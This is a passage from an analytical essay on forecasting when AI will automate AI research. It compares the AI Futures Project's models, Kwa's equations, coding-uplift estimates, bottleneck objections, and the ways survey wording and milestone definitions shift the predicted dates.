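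The simplest part of their forecast has therefore done well, and the combination of a bend with large early gains from AI research has done badly. A bend without those gains would have produced about 12 hours by now, and steady doubling would have produced about five. The actual figure of seven hours doesn't clearly favour either, and it doesn't rule out a levelling off at ten hours.

### Thirty-three parameters

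In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model. It still begins with METR's trend, but ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. A forecaster chooses the horizon that corresponds to the AC, and the model calculates how much effective compute is needed to reach it. The model then simulates how fast effective compute will grow, accounting for slower growth in chips and staff and for the speedup from AI's help with coding.

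After the AC, research taste becomes the main source of acceleration. How quickly the SAR follows depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste already is, and how fast it improves. In the median case, taste alone can't sustain an explosion, because each doubling of AI's uplift would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling is faster than the last.

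With Lifland's settings, the new model put the arrival of the superhuman coder up to five years later than the first *AI 2027* method did. Nearly all of the difference came from changes to the model and its parameters rather than new evidence about AI. About two years came from expecting less help from AI before the milestone, partly because the old model had not accounted for improvements getting harder to find. Assuming slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, accounting for the compute needed for experiments added another, and revised parameters added the rest.

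The new model has 33 parameters. One of them, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less effective compute than the last. In his note for METR, Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the predicted AC from 2028 to 2049. In a similar test, Kokotajlo replaced the bend with a steady exponential and kept his other settings, which delayed the predicted AC by five years, to 2034. When he also used a doubling time of about four months, the prediction became 2030.

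Kokotajlo wasn't sure that he should have left the other settings unchanged. Someone who rejects the bend probably also has a different idea of what a long horizon means, and might accept a much shorter horizon as enough for the AC. The range from 2028 to 2049 therefore exaggerates the disagreement among people with consistent views, but it does show that the model can't be used to choose between those views.

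### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa built his own model without time horizons. It has three equations:

*S*′ = *R* × *S*<sup>1−β</sup>

*R* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))<sup>α</sup> × *C*<sup>ζ</sup>

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E* / (*C* × *S*))<sup>*v*</sup>)

*S* is algorithmic efficiency and *S*′ is the speed at which it improves. *R* is the amount of research done, which depends on human labour *L* and compute *C*. The automated fraction *f* rises with effective compute, *C* × *S*, and reaches one half when effective compute equals *E*.

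If the exponent β is above zero, each gain in efficiency makes the next proportional gain harder. The exponents α and ζ set how much research grows with extra labour and extra compute. The parameter *v* is the speed of automation, and effective compute has to grow by a factor of e<sup>1/*v*</sup> to take *f* from 50% to 73%.

The term *L*/(1 − *f*) contains the feedback from automation. As AI takes over tasks, the staff concentrate on those that remain. At 99% automation, each remaining task has a hundred times as many people working on it as before automation, but with a typical α of 0.225, that multiplies research output by only 2.8. Compute usually matters more than automated labour in Kwa's model. With ζ at 0.675, compute growing 2.6-fold a year nearly doubles research output every year.

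Three of Kwa's assumptions push the date later. He used Amdahl's law, never let automation reach 100%, and assumed that capability can't grow superexponentially unless its inputs do. He also assumed that unlimited compute could produce unlimited progress with a fixed staff, which pushes the date earlier, but he thinks this makes little difference over the period he models.

With ranges for all eight parameters, the median date for 99% automation is 2032. The date depends most on β and 1/*v*. Even a β of 0.9, near the top of its range, delays the median only to 2034, and the median passes 2036 only if both parameters are high. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the work and says he doesn't put much weight on the exact year. He also thinks the model probably can't be tested against older data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

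### Ninety per cent, 99% or 99.9%

A simplified version of Kwa's model shows what the choice of threshold does to the date. Suppose that AI could do 40% of AI research in January 2026, that 1/*v* is 3, and that effective compute grows 13-fold every year, with no feedback from automation. Then:

years to reach *f* = (1/*v*) × [ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) − ln(0.4 / 0.6)] ÷ ln(13)

For 90%, this is 3 × (2.20 + 0.41) ÷ 2.56, or 3.0 years. The table also includes the two ends of Kwa's range for 1/*v*.

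| Automated fraction | Limit on uplift | 1/*v* = 1.5 | 1/*v* = 3 | 1/*v* = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 4.3 years |
| 99% | 100 times | 2.9 years | 5.9 years | 8.2 years |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 8.6 years | 12.0 years |

In the middle column, AI research is 90% automated at the start of 2029, 99% in late 2031 and 99.9% in the summer of 2034. A forecast for automating "nearly all" AI research could mean 90% or 99.9%, which are five and a half years apart. Near the top of the S-curve, every tenfold cut in the remaining human work takes about 2.7 years.

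Feedback would bring these dates forward, and slower growth in compute would push them back. In Kwa's full equations, with α at 0.225, ζ at 0.675 and β at 0.65, AI reaches 99% after roughly 6.2 years if compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and staff keep doubling. This is slightly later than in the simplified case, even with feedback, because efficiency gains get harder to find.

Kwa expects compute growth to fall to about twofold a year after 2029 and to keep falling, while staff growth drops to 10%. That delays 99% automation by a little over a year, to about 7.4 years, or 2033. At these values, it would take about 8.2 years without feedback from automation. A lower β would make that feedback much stronger, and nobody has measured β well.

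Lifland thought Kwa's model implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's output. The model's ranges cover uncertainty about its parameters but not its equations. It cannot represent the possibility that the last few per cent of research is harder to automate than an S-curve implies, for example because it consists of judgements that nobody can check.

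### Uplift instead of hours

Kwa also argued that rough estimates of uplift would narrow the date much more than time horizons can. Lifland doubted this, and Kwa replied with an example. An uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 implies that AI could do 37.5% of the work. If AI could do at most 20% a year earlier, the share is already rising steeply and would reach 95% at a time horizon of 14 years. That is much shorter than Lifland's 125 years, and Kwa thought it was evidence against dates after about 2045.

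Lifland asked where the 1.6 came from. Kwa had taken it from the AI Futures Project's own website, and Lifland then found that it should have been 1.8. The figure was the group's guess at how many extra engineers AI was equivalent to. Lifland mainly objected that people knew too little about current uplift, or how it would grow, for it to give much tighter dates. Kwa accepted that they needed better data. They agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better guide by the end of 2026.

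The AI Futures Project adopted it sooner than that. In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project conceded that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" for setting the AC requirement and made coding uplift its preferred measure. Its simplest version has three parameters. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at the AC, and a doubling every five months of the gain, meaning uplift minus one:

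months to AC = 5 × log<sub>2</sub>((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21

This points to spring 2028. Changing one number at a time shows where the uncertainty lies:

| Change | Months to AC |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32, as in the full model | 25 |
| Present uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated | 13 |
| Present uplift is 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
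| The gain doubles every ten months | 42 |

The choice of threshold hardly matters when extrapolating uplift. This is an improvement on extrapolating time horizons, where plausible thresholds run from a month to 125 years. The uncertainty is instead in the present level of uplift and its growth rate. METR can measure today's time horizon with known tasks, but nobody has a good measurement of today's uplift at an AI company.

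The evidence for the growth rate is especially weak. The figure from Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, which would mean the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the later model was unusually good for its date. But the earlier figure is a median among the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean, so some of the increase may come from asking different people and averaging differently. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly because he deferred to colleagues' impressions.

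Lifland's caution was therefore justified at the time, and largely still is. Uplift doesn't yet give much tighter dates than time horizon. Estimates of present uplift range from 1.04 to 4, which alone shifts the AC's date by two and a half years. Raising the required time horizon from one month to 125 years shifts it by a little over three years at the current doubling time. If a company published a careful trial of coding uplift every six months, Kwa could soon be right.

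The group's third measure is the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the AC, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three measures feed into the same simulation of effective compute and the same people guessed the threshold for each. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift parameters.

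## Objections to dating milestones from trends

Better tests and models would address many of the criticisms so far, but some critics doubt that any trend in AI capability, however well measured, can show when AI research will be automated.

### Newman's last one per cent

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman points out that the *AI 2027* scenario relies heavily on AI speeding up its own development. *AI 2027* estimates how long each step would take human researchers with no extra compute, then how much AI would speed up the work.

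| Step | People alone | Speed-up when the step begins |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 times |
| From there to an AI vastly better than the best researcher | 19 years | 25 times |
| From there to superintelligence, much better than people at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 times |

The scenario compresses well over a century of unaided human work into a few years. Newman objects that such a speed-up is possible only if AI helps with almost every detail. By Amdahl's law, if 1% of the work can't go any faster, the whole can't go more than 100 times as fast. His candidates for that 1% include cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. He expects the list to grow, because training a model for law or business planning may need experts in those fields.

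Applying Amdahl's law to the speed-ups above shows roughly which dates this affects. The calculation holds each speed-up constant during its step, so the totals are somewhat too long.

| Share of work AI can't speed up | Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | Superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 1.8 years |
| 1% | 8 months | 3.0 years |
| 5% | 10 months | 7.6 years |
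| 10% | 11 months | 13.4 years |

Tasks that are hard to automate could delay superintelligence by a decade but the superhuman researcher by only three months. Newman's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a sudden intelligence explosion than to an early date for automated AI research.

The scenario had anticipated the objection. It describes an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in running them. It argues that even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time, better choices could more than double the pace of progress. Newman replied that research involves too many different activities for one strength to make up for every weakness, and that good judgement about experiments will probably come late.

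He conceded more on the definitions, agreeing that his use of Amdahl's law had mainly depended on reading the milestones more narrowly than intended. Under the intended definitions, an AI that has reached a milestone has no weak skill left to slow the work down. Defenders of the scenario add that AI can work faster than people even at tasks it does no better. If it only matches people's skill at the last 1% of the work but does it 30 times as fast, the ceiling on the overall speedup rises from 100 times to 3,000.

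A bottleneck can delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher even if it couldn't slow that researcher down afterward. If the milestone requires ten skills, AI reaches it only when it acquires the last one. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of acquiring each skill by 2030. The chance of having all ten by then is also 50% if the skills always arrive together, but only about 0.1% if they arrive independently.

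One of the scenario's authors expects automation to be less uneven than Newman does, partly because research taste seems to carry over between fields. So far, automation has been quite uneven. OpenAI's agents, for example, are far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code for serving models. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat.

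### Can extra researchers make up for missing chips?

A commenter under Newman's post thought he had chosen the wrong bottleneck. If a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians worked at 1,000 times normal speed, the commenter reasoned, pure mathematics would surely advance more than 1,000 times as fast. AI researchers, however, have to run experiments, and a billion of them would have to wait for the same chips.

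Economists describe this with a formula in which research output *R* depends on labour *L* and compute *C*:

*R* = [*a* × *L*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*) × *C*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The weight *a* is labour's share, and ρ describes how easily labour and compute can replace each other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes a simple product of powers, which is what Kwa's model uses. When ρ is below zero, a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. The AI Futures Project's median is −0.15, as Kwa's note for METR reports. With compute fixed and *a* at 0.25, near the middle of Kwa's range, extra labour has these effects:

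| ρ | Research output with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times | Unlimited |
| −0.15 | 2.4 times | 6.8 times |
| −1, a more pessimistic value | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |

In the last row, even a large number of AI researchers would be almost useless without more chips. But a reader who added limits like this to Kwa's model found that they delayed the date it predicts by perhaps two years, because the supply of compute keeps growing anyway.

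The best recent evidence, METR's November study of Anthropic, found no significant limit on progress over the following 12 months from algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. But METR changed its view of these limits several times as it got more information, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it as saying "we are not confident in our current assessment". Even if no bottleneck appears within a year, one could still appear in 2029, when a company might have far more AI researchers per chip.

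METR's figures allow a rough check on Kwa's model. If AI alone raised Anthropic's pace 1.72-fold while compute grew as before, the whole gain must have come from algorithmic efficiency. At Kwa's starting rates:

- Effective compute would go from growing 13-fold a year to growing 13<sup>1.72</sup>-fold, or about 82-fold.
- Compute would still grow 2.6-fold, so efficiency would go from growing fivefold to about 32-fold.
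- On a logarithmic scale, efficiency would be growing 2.1 times as fast, so AI must have multiplied research output by about 2.1.

In Kwa's formula, that requires an uplift of about 30 with a typical exponent for labour, or about 9 with the highest exponent in his range. Few estimates of uplift are that high, and only Anthropic's informal staff polls gave a figure as high as 12. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

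METR may attribute too much of the acceleration to AI, or extra labour may make up for a shortage of chips better than it does in Kwa's model. For example, AI could catch faulty experiments before they waste compute.

A July 2026 experiment by METR is less encouraging for AI labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR expressed the costs of labour, chips and running AI in dollars, then asked at what budget AI and people would achieve the same improvement. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, at very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

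METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. People were better value than the AI above a break-even budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original. In this test the AI stopped producing useful ideas before it had spent the full budget, though newer models may do better.

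A shortage of chips would delay the AC and SAR by slowing the research that leads to them, but it wouldn't make their definitions harder to meet, because both definitions compare AI with people who would face the same shortage.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: no such point exists

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI isn't a milestone. The first atomic bomb test was one because it demonstrated a weapon nobody had before, and its power was immediately obvious. They see no similar threshold in AI. A new capability has little effect until someone builds a useful product with it and organisations reorganise their work around that product. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to change their layout. On this view, even a perfect forecast of capability would be little help in predicting when the effects will come.

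This argument is harder to apply to automated AI research, because the same company invents the tools, uses them and benefits from them. Toner and colleagues explain why adoption is quicker there. Researchers know their own models' strengths and can choose tasks to suit them. They often get new models before the public does, and the company tunes its tools for its own staff's work. One employee at the 2025 workshop had used internal tools to generate about 1,000 environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

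Quick adoption still doesn't guarantee a quick effect. In October 2026, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code without a significant speed-up. Capability, use and effect can therefore have different dates even within a single company, so a forecaster has to say which of them a date refers to.

Toner and colleagues adapt another idea from Kapoor, the "expanding pie", in which automation keeps creating new kinds of work for people. Suppose AI research took 100 hours of work in 2024, AI now does 90 of them, and progress now also requires 40 hours of new work that only people can do. AI has then automated 90% of the 2024 work, which limits uplift to a factor of ten, but only 64% of the current work (90 of 140 hours), which limits it to 2.8. The date of Kwa's 99% milestone could differ by many years depending on which set of work is counted.

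The objection is even stronger for work outside the company. Participants in the workshop disagreed about whether an AI that can do AI research would also be good at biology, manufacturing or running a business. It might be if it learns new tasks from very few examples. But if each field needs its own data and slow trial and error, the company's research could be fully automated years before much changes elsewhere. That is a good reason not to treat a date for SAR as a date for TED-AI.

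The effects might also stay hidden. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to use models that can do AI research only internally, and a fifth expected companies to release them. The first group usually cited keeping an advantage over competitors and saving scarce compute. Others thought companies would have to sell access because they need the money. If the first group is right, the public could see little change for months after a company reaches the milestone.

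### Abilities that current methods may lack

In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticized the assumption that progress on narrow tasks is a first step towards general intelligence. She quoted an old joke that this is like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. If general intelligence requires a different approach, extrapolating a trend in performance on narrow tasks would not reveal that.

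The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. As a forecast of AI capabilities, that claim has held up poorly, because time horizons have kept growing and AI has begun to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Marcus can reply that today's systems also write and run ordinary programs, which makes them closer to the hybrids he recommended than to the pure neural networks he criticized.

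That reply may be fair, but it doesn't support the case against relying on trends. A trend in AI capability includes the effects of whatever new methods companies adopt along the way, as it did when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Even if current methods lack something essential, the trend could continue, provided someone finds it in time.

Marcus's doubts about GPT-6 Astra in 2026 were narrower. He doubted that it could do open-ended work in the real world. Toner and colleagues list three abilities that AI probably needs for a high degree of research automation, which makes this kind of claim easier to check.

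| Ability | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Completing tasks that take people months | Not yet, but horizons on checkable tasks are doubling every 3.6 months |
| Handling messy tasks with vague goals and changing conditions | Some improvement, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful |
| Learning new facts and skills while working | Mostly workarounds, such as software that lets a model carry notes forward |

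The first gap is closing fast. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues described a path from coding tasks of one or two hours to research projects of more than 40 hours. Public models have covered most of that distance on METR's tasks in just over a year, though only at a 50% success rate.

The third gap is harder to judge. Notes may be enough for a project of several days, but nobody knows whether they would be enough for a year of research, in which a person gradually develops a feel for what works that they mostly couldn't write down.

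Toner and colleagues also arrange research skills on a ladder, from engineering to conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. A forecaster might therefore see little measurable progress on those skills until shortly before full automation. The lack of a trend line is a good reason to be uncertain, but it isn't evidence that AI is far from having those skills.

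### When the curve bends

Exponential growth has to end eventually, and the first part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like it. Suppose time horizons will level off at 1,000 working hours, or about six months. Starting from 27 hours, with both curves initially doubling about every 3.6 months, the two would diverge slowly:

| Date | Exponential growth | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
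| December 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| June 2027 | 86 hours | 81 hours |
| December 2027 | 272 hours | 219 hours |
| December 2028 | 2,743 hours | 738 hours |

After a year the curves would differ by only a fifth. METR's error bars have been much wider than that, so METR probably couldn't tell the curves apart by then. How much this matters depends on how the AC is defined. A forecaster who ignored the bend would misdate the AC by less than a month if she thought it required a one-month horizon, but if she thought it required ten years, she would predict a date for something that would never happen.

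Kwa responds to the S-curve objection by arguing that companies move from one S-curve to the next. They first scaled up pretraining, then training on human feedback, then reinforcement learning for agents, and then the computing a model does before it answers. He thinks even one or two more such methods could keep progress going. But companies' past success doesn't guarantee that they will find another, and the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* forecast for 2026 or 2027 could still come.

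Forecasters also have to choose which curve to extend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam wants forecasters to use records of real work, now that some companies publish them. The table extends three trends to a task length of one working month. The OpenAI rows use the rough curves fitted to the company's workplace success rates for March and October.

| Trend | Present horizon | Doubling time | Reaches one month |
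|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 27 hours | 3.6 months | Autumn 2027 |
| OpenAI's workplace tasks, 50% success | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | Spring 2029 |
| OpenAI's workplace tasks, 80% success | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

The last date shouldn't be taken seriously, because it comes from extending a line through two points for 15 years. But the dates in the first two rows are also a year and a half apart, and more accurate measurement wouldn't remove that gap. To choose between them, someone would have to decide whether the work the milestone describes is more like METR's tasks or OpenAI's.

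Lewis's objection that scales of AI capability lack equal steps also applies to bends in trend lines. The same progress can appear as a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, exponential growth in time horizon, and a plateau near 100% on an old benchmark. A bend or a straight line in one chart is therefore weak evidence about whether progress itself is slowing.

In February 2026, Kwa made the boldest claim on the other side. After trying several variations, he concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

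He defines the wall fairly strictly. Growth in compute and staff would have to slow around 2030, with no breakthrough in model design and nothing new for companies to spend their resources on. His own model already has compute and staff growing more slowly after 2029, and its median is still 2032. A chip shortage alone would therefore probably not invalidate his forecast.

But the "unless" covers much of what the critics are worried about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 90% chance of superhuman researchers before 2036 if there is no wall or slowdown, and 20% if there is. If she puts the chance of a wall or slowdown at 30%:

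(0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 69%

If the chance of a wall or slowdown is 50%, the result is 55%. She could agree with Kwa about every reasonable model and still be far from certain about 2036. A deliberate slowdown is also a real possibility. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's call for one, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

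Eli Lifland's complaint that Kwa's model was too confident about dates before 2040 seems right about the overall forecast. But Kwa has the stronger argument on the narrower point that a critic who expects a date after 2036 should say what will stop progress, and roughly when.

### The same evidence, read two ways

Toner and colleagues doubt that critics and supporters will converge as results come in. They found that people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau can both readily explain evidence against their view. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau see a lack of general intelligence, while those expecting rapid progress see poor software that someone will soon fix. If AI takes over more research tasks, those expecting rapid progress think the gains will compound, while those expecting a plateau say that AI has merely done the easy tasks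 first.

Such explanations weaken the evidence. Suppose a reader thinks the fast and slow views equally likely before reading that Anthropic's pace has doubled, and that this result had a 60% chance under the fast view. If it had a 30% chance under the slow view, the reader should now put the fast view at 60/(60 + 30), or 67%. But if the slow view implied quick gains on checkable tasks from the start, and the result had a 55% chance under it, the reader should move only to 52%.

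METR's study did change some minds. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Both held views that the result could contradict, so they had much more to learn from it than people whose views allow for either result.

Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies. Access to evidence may explain part of this disagreement, since company researchers see unreleased models and internal records. Self-selection may also contribute, because these researchers chose to work at companies that expect rapid progress. The study can't separate these explanations because it relied on 25 interviews, many of them arranged through personal recommendations.

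Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether human researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do. A company could record the hours its staff spend on kinds of work that didn't exist a year earlier, and how long each kind lasts before AI takes it over. If that time fell from a year to a few weeks, it would be hard to keep believing that research will go on producing new work for humans. If it stayed at a year while benchmark scores rose sharply, those who expect an intelligence explosion would have to explain why.

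## Stating a date when the definition is uncertain

Even after weighing these objections, a forecaster must still choose how to word the question, and a few words can move the answer by decades. The best evidence is the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median forecasts were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains how the survey produced such different answers.

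### One survey, two dates

The survey received replies from 2,778 people, about 15% of those contacted. One question was about tasks and the other about occupations, but both used the same standard, that unaided machines do the work better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents were told to ignore whether anyone would use the machines. Each respondent received a random subset of the questions, so differences between the people who answered probably don't explain the 69-year gap. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years.

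Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but the questions differed in more than one word. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption in the question about tasks, but not in the one about occupations. Some may also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks, or overlooked the instruction about actual use.

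The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone had a 50% chance of happening, and the other half gave its probability by certain fixed years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away, while the second group's probabilities implied 34 years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between about 2040 and 2057.

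The survey's dates also seem inconsistent. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, but only 24 years to outperform people at every task.

Changing the threshold can matter as much as changing the unit. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast was 25 years until AI had an even chance of being able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and 50 years for 99% of them.

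More recent forecasters tend to define the milestone, but in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose definition compares AI with top experts, had a median of 2050. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a median of 2034 for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, with a 25% chance by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045. Both the milestone and the forecaster differ, so nobody can tell how much of the 16-year gap between the medians comes from the wording.

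For their interviews with AI researchers, Field and colleagues borrowed a term for AI that automates AI research. Its originator had meant AI able to replace any remote research worker at a leading company. To avoid steering participants, the interviewers defined it for them as AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. Today's coding agents probably meet this looser definition already. Seventeen of the 25 participants described much the same path, from coding assistants to independent researchers, but someone using the looser definition could say the milestone was reached near the start of that path.

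### Two founders, two kinds of AGI

In October 2026, the *Free Press Journal* reported that Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and quoted him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer." On 25 November, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

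Legg and Hassabis could agree about what every future model will be able to do and still give different dates, because they define AGI differently. Legg's estimate covers the next 13 months, and Hassabis's range ends between October 2028 and October 2029, which a newspaper could report as a disagreement of a year or two. By minimal AGI, Legg means an AI that can do the kinds of thinking a typical person can do. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and almost no typical person would pass his general relativity test.

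The company's safety researchers use another level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses timelines for "exceptional AGI", a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and calls a timeline short if such a system arrives before 2030. A date "from Google DeepMind" could therefore refer to any of three milestones.

Some people think AGI has already arrived. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 met this definition. Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, as did others.

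Legg and Hassabis also differ in the form of their forecasts. Legg gives a deadline and a probability, while Hassabis gives only a span of time, and "within three years" could mean a 50% or a 90% chance. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds the same problem in Anthropic's predictions. Only some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%.

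### Doubling the wait or adding a few months

Cotra's claim that a new definition can double or triple a short forecast seems to conflict with another common claim, that fast progress will bring all the milestones within months of each other. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a version of this second claim in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He argues that a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI, so TED-AI would soon follow. It would then hardly matter which of the two a forecaster had dated.

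Both claims can be true, because Cotra is talking about a ratio and Mowshowitz about a length of time. If *w* is the wait for the earlier milestone and *g* is the gap between the two milestones:

later wait ÷ earlier wait = (*w* + *g*) ÷ *w* = 1 + *g*/*w*

Definitions matter more, in relative terms, as a milestone gets closer. A three-year gap between the dates that two definitions give adds a tenth to a forecast of 30 years, doubles a forecast of three years, and triples a forecast of 18 months. But if faster progress shortens the time to the milestone and the gap in the same proportion, their ratio stays the same while the gap shrinks from years to months.

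| Forecast | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Ratio of waits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of paid tasks, 25 years | 99% of paid tasks, 50 years | 2.0 | 25 years |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, 24 years | Every occupation, 93 years | 3.9 | 69 years |
| Simplified version of Kwa's model, January 2026 | 90% of AI research, 3.0 years | 99% of AI research, 5.9 years | 2.0 | 2.9 years |
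| Cotra, April 2026 | Adequacy, 2 years | Supremacy, 5 years | 2.5 | 3 years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR, 8 months | TED-AI, 14 months | 1.8 | 6 months |

Cotra's row comes from her full post in Planned Obsolescence. She expected AI research to reach adequacy, where AI can make some progress alone, within a couple of years. She thought parity could take another couple of years, and supremacy, where people only get in the way, one more year after that. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR at some point in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The last row is rougher because it uses the middle of each of these ranges.

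The gaps in the table run from 69 years to six months, while the ratios stay between about 2 and 4. Whether the gap or the ratio matters depends on the decision. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law would be too late for either SAR or TED-AI on the November dates, so it can ignore the difference. A company that needs a year to secure its models against theft would be too late for SAR but just in time for TED-AI.

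The claim that milestones will arrive close together also depends on a strong feedback loop, which is uncertain. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He gave a 10% chance that it would take less than three months, 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten. He called these numbers unstable, and progress has sped up since, but Davidson, who had studied fast takeoffs closely, still thought "within months" was unlikely.

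Milestones that depend on people's behaviour are even less likely to fall close together. Alexander separates the date when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the date when it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the second comes less than three years after the first, and a 50% chance that it comes less than ten years after. Personal computers took about 20 years to come into use at most jobs after they became invaluable for most jobs. SAR and TED-AI could arrive in the same year while most offices still worked as they do now.

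### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has published more dates than most forecasters, so its record is useful for seeing how changing the milestone affects the date. The table combines the project's own history with its April, August and November 2026 updates. In that history, "AGI" means TED-AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
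| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | TED-AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | TED-AI | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
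| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

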